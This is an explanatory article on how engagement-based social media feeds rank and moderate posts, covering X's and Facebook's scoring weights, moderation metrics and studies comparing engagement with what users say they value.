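# Engagement-based feeds, user well-being and the filtering of harmful posts

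## How a feed ranks posts and how moderation works with it

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social platform such as Facebook, X or TikTok shows each user. The accounts a person follows usually publish more than that person could read, and platforms add posts from strangers, so software has to choose which posts appear and in what order. On most large platforms, it chooses mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means users' observable actions on a post, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting and sharing. A second system, an automated filter, scores the same posts for signs that they break the platform's written rules against such things as threats, nudity and spam. If a post scores high, the platform may send it to a human reviewer, remove it or demote it, which means leaving it up but showing it lower in feeds or to fewer people.

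Anyone who builds or audits such a platform faces three questions. The first is whether the ranking target, the quantity that the feed's algorithm maximises, serves users by raising their welfare. User welfare means how well off people are by their own considered preferences, their satisfaction with life or their health, and heavy use of an app is not proof of any of these. The second question is whether the filter catches the posts it should. The third is what happens when the filter learns from its own past decisions, since a violating post (one that breaks the written rules) that it missed last year can appear in this year's training data as an example of a harmless one.

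### From upload to candidate

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, publishes descriptions of its ranking systems. X, formerly Twitter, has gone further and published code. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* in August 2026 that X's latest release includes the filters for problematic posts as well as the ranking. An outsider can use the two companies' publications to trace most of the steps between uploading a post and showing it to a user.

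Platforms check posts before ranking them. The code that X (2026) released in May includes a service whose classifiers look for spam, sort posts by category and enforce the platform's rules. Facebook excludes posts it has flagged as violating from the pool it uses to fill feeds, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026). A flag is a mark that a post may be violating, made by the filter, a user or a moderator. Most posts pass these checks and then wait until somebody opens the app.

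When a person opens the feed, the platform gathers candidate posts. Facebook collects posts from the person's friends, groups and Pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. X collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and also searches posts from everyone else. For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. X then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain keywords the user has muted.

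Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that posts from accounts a user doesn't follow must comply with both Facebook's ordinary rules and a separate set of Recommendation Guidelines. So Facebook can show a post to its author's followers but not recommend it to anyone else.

### The scoring formula

For each remaining candidate, a model estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of many actions. The May notes from X list fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, following the author, and also blocking or reporting. Meta runs more than 100 prediction models for Facebook's feed. The platform then has to turn all these estimates into one number, and X does it with a weighted sum:

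score(u, p) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, and i runs over the types of engagement. Pᵢ(u, p) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives to that action. Unwelcome actions such as blocks and reports carry negative weights. The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses the weights, which largely define the ranking target.

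The following example uses X's weights from August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. Post A is a friend's photographs of a new garden. Post B is a jibe at the political party the user votes for. The probabilities below are invented.

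| Engagement type | Chance for A | Chance for B | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 0.02 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Repost | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Score | | | | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is more than seven times as likely to like post A. If the reply weight drops from 5 to 1 and the posts, user and predictions stay the same, post A scores 0.19 and post B scores 0.13, so post A ranks first. The order switches at a reply weight of exactly 2.

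*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through X's August code, explains that the ranking formula multiplies each weight by a predicted probability and does not count likes or reports already received. A report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, but this does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as a circulated figure suggested. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post lowers its score for that viewer by 0.023 points, while a 20% chance of a like adds 0.1.

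In the summer of 2026, X raised the weight its feed gives to replies to friends' posts in order to reduce "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait. By his account, ragebait fell by an order of magnitude after the change. He called the change a 15x boost, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5, a fourfold increase, and does so only for original posts between people who follow each other. The size of the fall is Bier's own estimate, but the formula gives reason to expect a fall, since posts that draw angry replies to strangers rank relatively lower when replies to friends count for more.

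These settings change over time, so an audit of the weights needs a date. Mick, a user who tracks each release, concludes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

### Final order and visibility

After computing the weighted sum, X adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which prevents one account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system then selects the 50 highest-scoring posts and runs a visibility check, which can allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it. Only 35 posts reach the user. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the system selects extra posts because the check will drop some of them. The check is also stricter for strangers' posts,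 because 26 of its rules don't apply when the user follows the author. The reason seems to be that users lose little when a stranger's post is wrongly hidden, but they have asked to see posts from the accounts they follow.

Facebook makes moderation part of ranking. Meta scores a post by combining predictions, including whether the post is problematic and should get less distribution. Moderation can therefore act on a post before, during and after ranking. If few people see a post, it may have been moderated at any of these stages, or it may not have been interesting enough to rank highly.

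### Reports, review and appeal

Once the post is on screens, users can report it, and a reviewer then compares it with the rules. Reviewers need these reports to enforce some rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021) gave the example of bullying, where the company sometimes required a report from the person affected before it would remove anything, because an outsider often cannot tell an insult from a joke between friends. Reviewers have traditionally been people, but Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that large language models would take over more of this work over the next few years, leaving people the most sensitive and difficult cases.

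If the platform removes a post, its author can usually appeal. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company doesn't offer appeals in cases with extreme safety concerns, and it also restores posts without an appeal when it discovers a mistake. Appeals correct only some of the errors, though. If an author doesn't appeal a wrongful removal, it looks the same in the records as a correct one.

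Reporting also depends on ranking, because people have to see a post before they can report it. A violating post with a low rank may therefore collect no reports, while one with a high rank may collect thousands, but only after it has done harm.

### What the platform learns from

Platforms improve both systems with three kinds of record, and each has its own gap.

Engagement logs record what each user did with each post on the screen. They are vast and cost almost nothing to collect. A platform that ranks by them relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. But the logs don't record motive. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which this mattered a good deal, because people engage with some posts in agreement and others in fury, and the platform treats both as a wish for more. The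 trouble was with replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions, 404 Media reported, but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. One line of theory models each user as two selves, an impulsive one that clicks and a reflective one that may regret it. The logs also contain no data on posts that the platform never showed.

Moderation decisions are the second record. Every removal, approval or successful appeal leaves a label that records whether the post was judged to break the rules. This record omits posts that no filter, user or moderator ever picked out, a defect that statisticians call selective labels. The same defect affects the "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that a platform's software found before anyone reported them. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech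 on Facebook. Meta also warned that the rate does not show what the company is missing. A platform that removed only ten posts in a year would score 100% if its software found all ten.

Surveys record stated preferences, meaning what people say they want. Facebook asks users whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model to predict the answer for other posts. Outside researchers can also survey users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users to judge individual tweets, including whether they wanted to see more like them. Surveys cover only a tiny fraction of posts and only the people willing to answer. People may also give answers that make them seem more high-minded than they are, and asking readers what they want will not reveal harm to others, such as the target of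 a popular insult.

### Measuring the filter

The basic measures are easiest to learn on an invented platform that receives 10 million posts a day, of which 100,000 are violating. Its base rate, the share of all submitted posts that are violating, is 1%. On a real platform, nobody knows how many posts are violating.

If 10 out of 1,000 uploaded posts violate the platform's rules, the base rate is 1%. The filter gives every post a score from 0 to 1 and acts on those above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it might act on 12 posts, 6 of which violate the rules. Precision is the share of flagged or removed posts that are violating, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of all violating posts that the filter catches, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.5, the filter might act on 40 posts and catch 9 of the violating ones, which would raise recall to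 90% and lower precision to 22.5%. The base rate would still be 1%, because it depends only on what people upload.

Prevalence is the share of content views that go to violating posts the platform failed to stop. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, suppose the filter removes its 6 violating posts before anyone sees them, leaving 4 in circulation, and the 1,000 posts attract 100,000 views in total. If the 4 missed posts get 50 of those views between them, prevalence is 0.05%. If one of them spreads widely and the 4 together get 3,000 views, prevalence is 3%, sixty times higher, with the same uploads and the same filter. Prevalence can therefore be far below the base rate or above it, depending on what the filter stops and how the ranking distributes views, and a change in the ranking weights could raise it overnight.

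Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) says the company counts views because people may see a violating post a million times or not at all. Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having staff label the posts in them, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. The method assumes that harm grows in proportion to views, which is reasonable for nudity but less so for a threat, which can do harm even if only its target reads it. The estimate also depends on how reviewers label posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%, and attributed the apparent rise to changes in how Meta trained reviewers and organised their work.

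Meta now also publishes precision, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Such figures sound very different depending on the denominator. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that mistaken removals made up about one in ten removals and less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, the second figure could still mean more than 100 million mistaken removals.

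Recall is harder to measure than precision. A platform can check precision by reviewing the posts it removed, but for recall it also has to estimate how many violating posts nobody flagged. To make that estimate, staff have to label an audit sample of posts drawn at random, regardless of the scores the filter gave them.

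## Testing whether engagement tracks what users value

Ranking by predicted engagement serves users well if people engage most with the posts they value most. When they don't, a company may still rank by engagement because it wants something other than user welfare, or because it wants its users to be well off but can't tell from their behaviour whether they are. Both can be true of the same company. Better measurement helps with the second problem but does little for the first, since a company can know what its users value and still choose not to rank by it.

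The first explanation is based on advertising. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a business model that depends on users viewing or clicking as many ads as possible, so the algorithm has to show posts that keep users on the platform. If insults keep users there longer than photographs of gardens do, the company earns more from showing insults, even if users dislike them.

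*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a platform run only to make its users happy and shows that it can still make them worse off. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the bowl alone. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed on the user's behalf, using only the user's past activity, would have the same problem.

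### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a session as a string of posts and the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If the post doesn't appeal, the reflective self takes over and decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it does so knowing that the impulsive self may take control later. Four numbers describe the situation:

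- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. (In the scoring formula earlier, p stood for a post.)
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants another. They call this span.
- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self for as long as it wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time a post takes.

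A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each post, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as posts keep hooking the impulsive self. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average. The user gains nothing from them and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives the expected session length, E[T], and the expected utility, E[S], where utility means the net benefit to the reflective self:

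E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The platform observes T, which stands for engagement in this model, but never S.

The table below compares a starting feed with three altered versions, with W set to 1. In the starting feed, the first phase lasts two posts, each with a net gain of 3, and the second phase lasts one post, with a net loss of 1, so utility is 5.

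| Feed | p | q | v | Posts per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Padded out | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

All three changes double the session from three posts to six, so they would look equally successful in an A/B test, which shows two versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups. But holding the user's interest longer nearly triples utility, while making the feed more moreish cuts it by more than half. In the padded feed, users need more posts to get what they came for and each post is worth less to them, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

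Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if one feed maximises engagement and a different one maximises utility, the engagement-maximising feed must have either higher moreishness or a longer span with lower value. Higher moreishness doesn't always lower utility, because moreish posts are often more enjoyable too. With q fixed, a small increase in p lowers utility if v rises by less than W(1 − q)/(1 − p)² per unit of p. This threshold rises steeply as p approaches 1.

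For example, suppose v = 3 + 2p, q = 0.5 and W = 1. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions grow from two posts to three and utility rises from 4 to 5. Beyond that point, sessions keep growing but utility falls. At p = 0.8, the user views six posts for a utility of 3.2. At about p = 0.88, sessions exceed nine posts and utility reaches zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

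Engagement works as a ranking target if no posts are very moreish and all have roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a post's moreishness p never exceeds a, and its value v stays within b of a typical value v₀, then ranking by engagement reduces the user's utility by at most 2b × E[T] + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a), where E[T] is the expected session length on the feed that would be best for the user. With a and b both at 0.1, v₀ at 4 and an expected session of five posts, the loss is at most about 1.5, out of a utility of roughly 15.

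The model assumes that the reflective self is the right judge of welfare. It also assumes that people open an app only after weighing whether the visit is worth it, which is doubtful because people sometimes pick up their phones without knowing why.

### Signals that separate good engagement from bad

An auditor can't distinguish the altered feeds in the table by session length, so they need a second signal. The simplest approach is to ask users how they feel after a session and check whether longer sessions go with greater satisfaction. In the model, if p is greater than q, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions lengthen. If it rises before it falls, the posts are probably valuable but also moreish.

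An auditor can also ask users how long they meant to stay. In the model, they want to view 1/(1 − q) posts and actually view p/(1 − p) more than that, so an average excess of four posts implies that p is 0.8. A platform shouldn't simply minimise this excess, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

Some behaviour is informative too. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the feed has probably become more moreish. A reminder to take a break makes little difference to somebody who still wants to read, but it gives a hooked user the chance to leave, so many users leaving after each reminder suggests that the feed is very moreish. If people watch much more celebrity gossip but only a little more science after a platform introduces autoplay, that suggests gossip is the more moreish of the two. As Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, these interpretations depend on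 the designer's prior beliefs about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which can't come from the data alone.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper for the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, proposed inferring utility from the timing of return visits. In the model above, a user either visits or doesn't. In theirs, each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, partly through an impulsive pull that fades fast and partly through the usefulness of what the user saw, which fades slowly. The rate at which a user returns at time t is:

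λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t − t′)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over the user's past visits, at times t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit without their influence. On average, one visit triggers a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on which posts the user saw. The impulse effect fades at rate b₁ and the usefulness effect at rate b₂, and the model requires b₁ to be larger than b₂.

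Suppose a visit triggers 0.4 extra visits through impulse and 0.4 through usefulness, and that the impulse effect decays at b₁ = 2 per day and the usefulness effect at b₂ = 0.1 per day. Immediately after the visit, impulse adds 0.8 visits a day to the user's rate and usefulness adds only 0.04. Three days later, impulse adds about 0.002 and usefulness about 0.03. A return within hours is therefore mostly a sign of impulse, while a return after several days is mostly a sign that the earlier visit was useful. Software can compare what users saw before each kind of return to estimate what each user finds useful, then rank posts by that estimate.

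Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the data are enough to distinguish impulse from usefulness. But they tested the method only on synthetic data, and they left out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whether or not the visits benefit them. This is a serious gap because the method identifies impulse purely by how fast it fades, so it will count a compulsion that lasts for months as usefulness.

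### What users say about the posts they see

A more direct test is to ask people about individual posts. In February 2023, for their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of their 806 users: the ten at the top of the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets addresses the common objection that an angry feed may only reflect the angry accounts a person has chosen to follow. Another common objection is that people may prefer the angrier tweets even among accounts they follow, so the survey mixed the two sets in random order and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

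Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the political side the reader opposed, by 0.24 SD. Milli and colleagues based the SD on how much the answers varied for the chronological tweets. Readers felt angrier themselves, by 0.27 SD, and worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, but also a little happier. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The researchers also put the questions about each tweet's content to GPT-4, and its answers showed differences in the same direction, so the result doesn't depend only on readers' judgment of tone.

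Users rated the engagement timeline slightly higher overall than the chronological timeline, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological timeline. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the algorithm was showing users what they value.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's stated preferences, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets by the other side were dropped, and hostility fell because users had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement timeline. A feed that ranks by stated preference could therefore show people more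 of what they already agree with.

This tilt may not be inevitable. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile, the timeline became much less hostile without the extra tilt.

The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it captured their reactions at one moment. A tweet can briefly make someone think worse of the other side without changing their politics. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties.

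Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the stated preferences of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 with their engagement. Participants first spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, engaging as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

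In an interview, each participant then chose one of three invented characters (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built that character a feed from 15 real Facebook posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this engagement feed even less than random orderings did. They leaned left, as the participants did overall, but mixed posts from both political sides about as much as the engagement feed did. They also put more trustworthy sources at the top, and most participants found them more satisfying than the engagement feed, which one participant called a "war zone".

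The study can't show how common the gap between stated and revealed preferences is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news and then given it at most one coin. The engagement feed was also a weak comparison, since it put posts in the same order for everyone, while real feeds adapt to the user. The task may also explain the political variety. Participants chose what somebody else should see, from a pool that the researchers had balanced, whereas the Twitter users said what they wanted for themselves. People may well recommend more variety to others than they want in their own feeds.

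### Taking toxic posts away

A company can't learn from surveys how people would behave, or how much advertising revenue it would lose, if it showed fewer of the posts that users say they dislike. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this without the platforms' help. In 2022 they recruited 742 users who installed a browser extension that recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic text from 391 of them for six weeks, without notice.

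The extension scored every post and comment with an open-source classifier and hid anything above 0.3, a score meant to indicate that three in ten people would find the text toxic. It hid about 7% of what the platforms served and reduced the average toxicity of what users saw by 73%. The platforms' algorithms didn't appear to adjust, since they kept serving equally toxic material to both groups.

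| Effect of hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active minutes per day | −1.3 (9%) | No clear change | −0.6 (7%) |
| Ads shown per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

Users spent about as long on Twitter as before, but they opened it 1.4 fewer times a day. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, across 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing. Most of that time went to other social media, such as Reddit. The effects on engagement were stronger among people whose feeds were initially more toxic.

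These results support the incentive explanation. If a company hides toxic posts, it shows fewer ads and loses some of its users' time to competitors. The sums were small, about $440 across all users by the researchers' rough estimate, but they would add up over billions of accounts. Some of the evidence is fragile. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a stricter method that treats each person's days as related, the overall fall in engagement was significant only at the 10% level, although the fall in the toxicity of users' own posts remained significant at the usual 5% level.

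The experiment provides less evidence about welfare. Hiding toxic posts led people to use the platforms less. Under revealed preference, this means that they liked the platforms less and were worse off. In a final survey, the two groups didn't differ significantly in well-being, but only about half of the users could be matched to answers, and the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

To measure clicking separately from liking, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 4,120 people each transcribed two practice posts. The second post was either toxic or a milder version of the same text. In one pair, changing a single word turned a declaration of hatred for Black people into a complaint about Mondays. In the other, an insult with a swear word became a polite remark that the reader was misguided. Participants could click to see the comments, for no extra pay. They then named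 the lowest payment they would accept to transcribe 100 posts. A higher figure suggested that they found the task more unpleasant.

People who saw a toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, compared with an average of 34%. The hateful post had a larger effect, 9.4 points. Yet people who saw it rated their practice posts 24 out of 100 for entertainment, compared with 35 in the Mondays group, and asked for $0.62 more to continue. The swearing raised entertainment ratings and did not change the price people asked for. So a post can attract more clicks even when people enjoy it less, depending on the kind of toxicity.

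The evidence of an actual loss in welfare is weaker, because the $0.62 difference is no longer statistically significant when participants from a pilot study are excluded. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not mention welfare in the abstract of the version they revised in May 2026. An auditor also cannot assume that hiding toxic posts helps the people who would have read them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which hiding toxic posts slightly worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression.

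### The case for engagement

Ranking by engagement still often selects the better post. The Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement timeline overall, even though the alternative consisted entirely of posts from accounts they had chosen themselves.

Milli and colleagues also cite Twitter's internal experiments, in which users spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked timeline than with the chronological one. This is weak evidence that users value the engagement-ranked timeline more, because time spent is the measure in dispute. A user who moved from the more moreish feed in the table above to the starting feed would also spend less time on the platform, and would be better off. The evidence would be stronger if people who had tried both feeds deliberately went back to the engagement-ranked one, or if people with a chronological feed stopped opening the app.

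Stated preferences can be aspirational. Somebody may ask for long articles about public policy and then scroll past every one, in which case the scrolling is arguably better evidence of their preferences. Kim and colleagues used invented characters partly so that participants would feel less pressure to give respectable answers about themselves, but this probably pushed the answers further towards what people ought to read. Two of the 20 participants wanted to build a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up with something close to the engagement feed. Another two built engaging feeds on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company's goal is to keep people on the site as long as possible.

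It makes sense for an auditor to look for the kinds of post on which clicks and survey answers conflict, because there is no reason to treat either as the truth about welfare.

### The comparison to run first

The best place to start is a blind comparison like the one on Twitter. For each user in a random sample, the auditor takes the top ten posts from the engagement ranking and ten from a simple alternative, such as the latest posts from accounts the user follows. The auditor surveys the user with the two sets mixed and unlabelled, asking whether they want more posts like each one. Before seeing the answers, the auditor chooses the categories to compare, including politics, news, friends' posts and any others that seem important. The auditor then compares the two sets' ratings and engagement within each category.

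An outsider can use a browser extension to test whether engagement tracks what users value. Someone inside the company can also check old A/B tests to see whether the changes that raised engagement raised survey ratings too.

If the engagement ranking gets more engagement and higher ratings in a category, the platform can reasonably keep using it there. If it gets more engagement but lower ratings, the auditor should next test that category for moreishness, using break reminders, return visits and questions about regretted time. On Twitter in February 2023, political tweets would have been the category to investigate.

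## Choosing a ranking target other than engagement

When users engage most with posts they would rather not see, the platform needs another ranking target, at least for those kinds of post. It rarely has to drop engagement altogether, and usually adds a weighted prediction of the new target to each post's score. Possible targets differ in how the platform obtains the data for them and in how easily publishers can exploit them once they know what affects ranking.

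### Facebook's 2018 change

The simplest option is to keep ranking by engagement but change which kinds count most. Facebook did this in January 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that the change would be good for well-being because talking to people does users more good than passively watching videos. The company was also worried about its business, because users had been commenting and posting less.

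*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) used internal documents to describe Facebook's point system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points for how close the two people interacting were. Before those adjustments, four substantial comments (120 points) outweighed a hundred likes, even if the commenters were arguing.

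Jonah Peretti, then the head of BuzzFeed, soon complained to Facebook that publishers' most divisive material was going viral, which gave them a reason to produce more of it. European political parties made similar complaints to Facebook's researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50% to 80%.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. In their model, a click adds 1 point to a news item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. Popular items appear higher in the list and so attract more clicks. If η is 100, an item earns 300 points when 100 moderate readers click on it and 2 of them share it. Another item earns 210 points when 10 readers with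 extreme views click on it and 2 of them share it. Without the bonus for likes and shares, the totals would be 100 and 10.

People with more extreme views engaged more actively in the researchers' first experiment. In the second, participants clicked on items in lists that earlier participants' clicks had reordered. A ranking with a large bonus for active engagement and separate lists for left, centre and right led to more extreme and polarised reading than a ranking with neither feature. D'Ignazi and colleagues interpret Facebook's 2018 change as an increase in both the engagement bonus and the separation of users. The second experiment varied the two together, so only the researchers' simulations can separate their effects. The experiment also measured clicks, not changes in belief.

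Facebook later reversed parts of the change. In spring 2020 it stopped using predicted reshares to boost civic and health posts, after tests showed that this reduced false content. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg resisted extending the fix to other topics if it would greatly reduce engagement. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* that Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight, once equal to five likes, to zero in September 2020, and that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

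X's 2026 bonus for replies between people who follow each other relies on a similar idea. Facebook's experience suggests judging the bonus by what publishers and political parties post several months later, once they have had time to adapt.

### Predicting survey answers

Surveys cover only a tiny share of posts, so a platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict what users would say about the rest. This takes five steps.

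1. The platform picks views at random and asks each user about the post they have just seen. If it asked only about posts that people clicked on, it would learn nothing about posts they value without clicking.
2. It stores each answer with facts it knew before showing the post, such as the topic, the format, the user's relationship to the author and what the user did with similar posts.
3. Software finds the weights for these facts that best reproduce the answers. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the predicted chance of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a starting value plus the weights of all the facts that apply.
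4. The platform tests the model on answers it kept out of the training data. Of the posts with a predicted chance of about 70%, roughly 70% should have received a "yes".
5. The model then makes a prediction for every candidate post, and the platform multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the score.

In the earlier example, a friend's garden photographs scored 0.27 and a political jibe scored 0.45. Suppose z starts at −0.2, rises by 0.9 for a close friend's post and falls by 0.7 for a political attack. The photographs then have z = 0.7 and a 67% chance of a "yes", and the jibe has z = −0.9 and a 29% chance. The photographs rank first if the survey weight is above about 0.47.

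A few thousand survey answers are enough to estimate averages but not much more. With 4,000 answers, the overall share of "yes" has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If only 80 of those answers concern local news, the margin for local news is about 11 points, too wide to show whether users value it slightly more or less than other posts. The model fills such gaps using answers from similar users and about similar posts, so it is least accurate for people with unusual tastes and for languages that few respondents speak. It may also rely heavily on the platform's plentiful engagement data, in which case its predictions partly reproduce the engagement target they are supposed to correct.

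Non-response can reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical feed, 60% of viewers find celebrity gossip worth their time. Satisfied viewers answer the survey 3% of the time, but dissatisfied viewers answer only 1% of the time because they scroll on. Out of 1,000 viewers, 18 answer "yes" and 4 answer "no", so gossip appears to have 82% approval. If 70% of viewers value science posts, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to answer, science appears to have 70% approval. The platform would rank gossip above science, although more viewers value science.

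Giving some answers more weight can correct for differences the platform observes, such as heavy users responding more often, but not for the error in the gossip figure, where the chance of answering depends on the answer itself. To estimate the size of that error, the platform could pay a random group of users to respond and compare their answers with everyone else's.

Surveys also interrupt people, and asking too often will probably lower the response rate. Publishers can't know which users will get a question, so they will find this signal harder to game than comments, though they can still copy whatever features the model associates with a "yes". Even honest answers may not filter out hostile posts. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference left attacks on the other side about as common as before.

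### "Show me less" buttons

A "not interested" button gives users a clear way to object to a post. Replies are more ambiguous, since people also reply in anger. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that X's algorithm misinterprets Democrats' replies in particular, though nobody has yet tested this causally.

In early December, X gave a press a weight of −55.72. At that weight, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a press lowers a post's score by about 0.056, roughly the amount that an 8% chance of a like adds.

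The signal is easy to collect, but it is sparse if most users never press the button. It is also ambiguous, because someone may press it if they dislike the author, are tired of the topic or have seen the same joke too often. Organised groups can also press it on their opponents' posts. X's formula limits the damage because it doesn't count presses directly, but the model still learns from them.

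### Long-term retention

Retention measures whether users still return weeks or months later. Ranking for it seems to answer the objection that engagement rewards momentary impulses, since people should eventually leave a feed that wastes their time.

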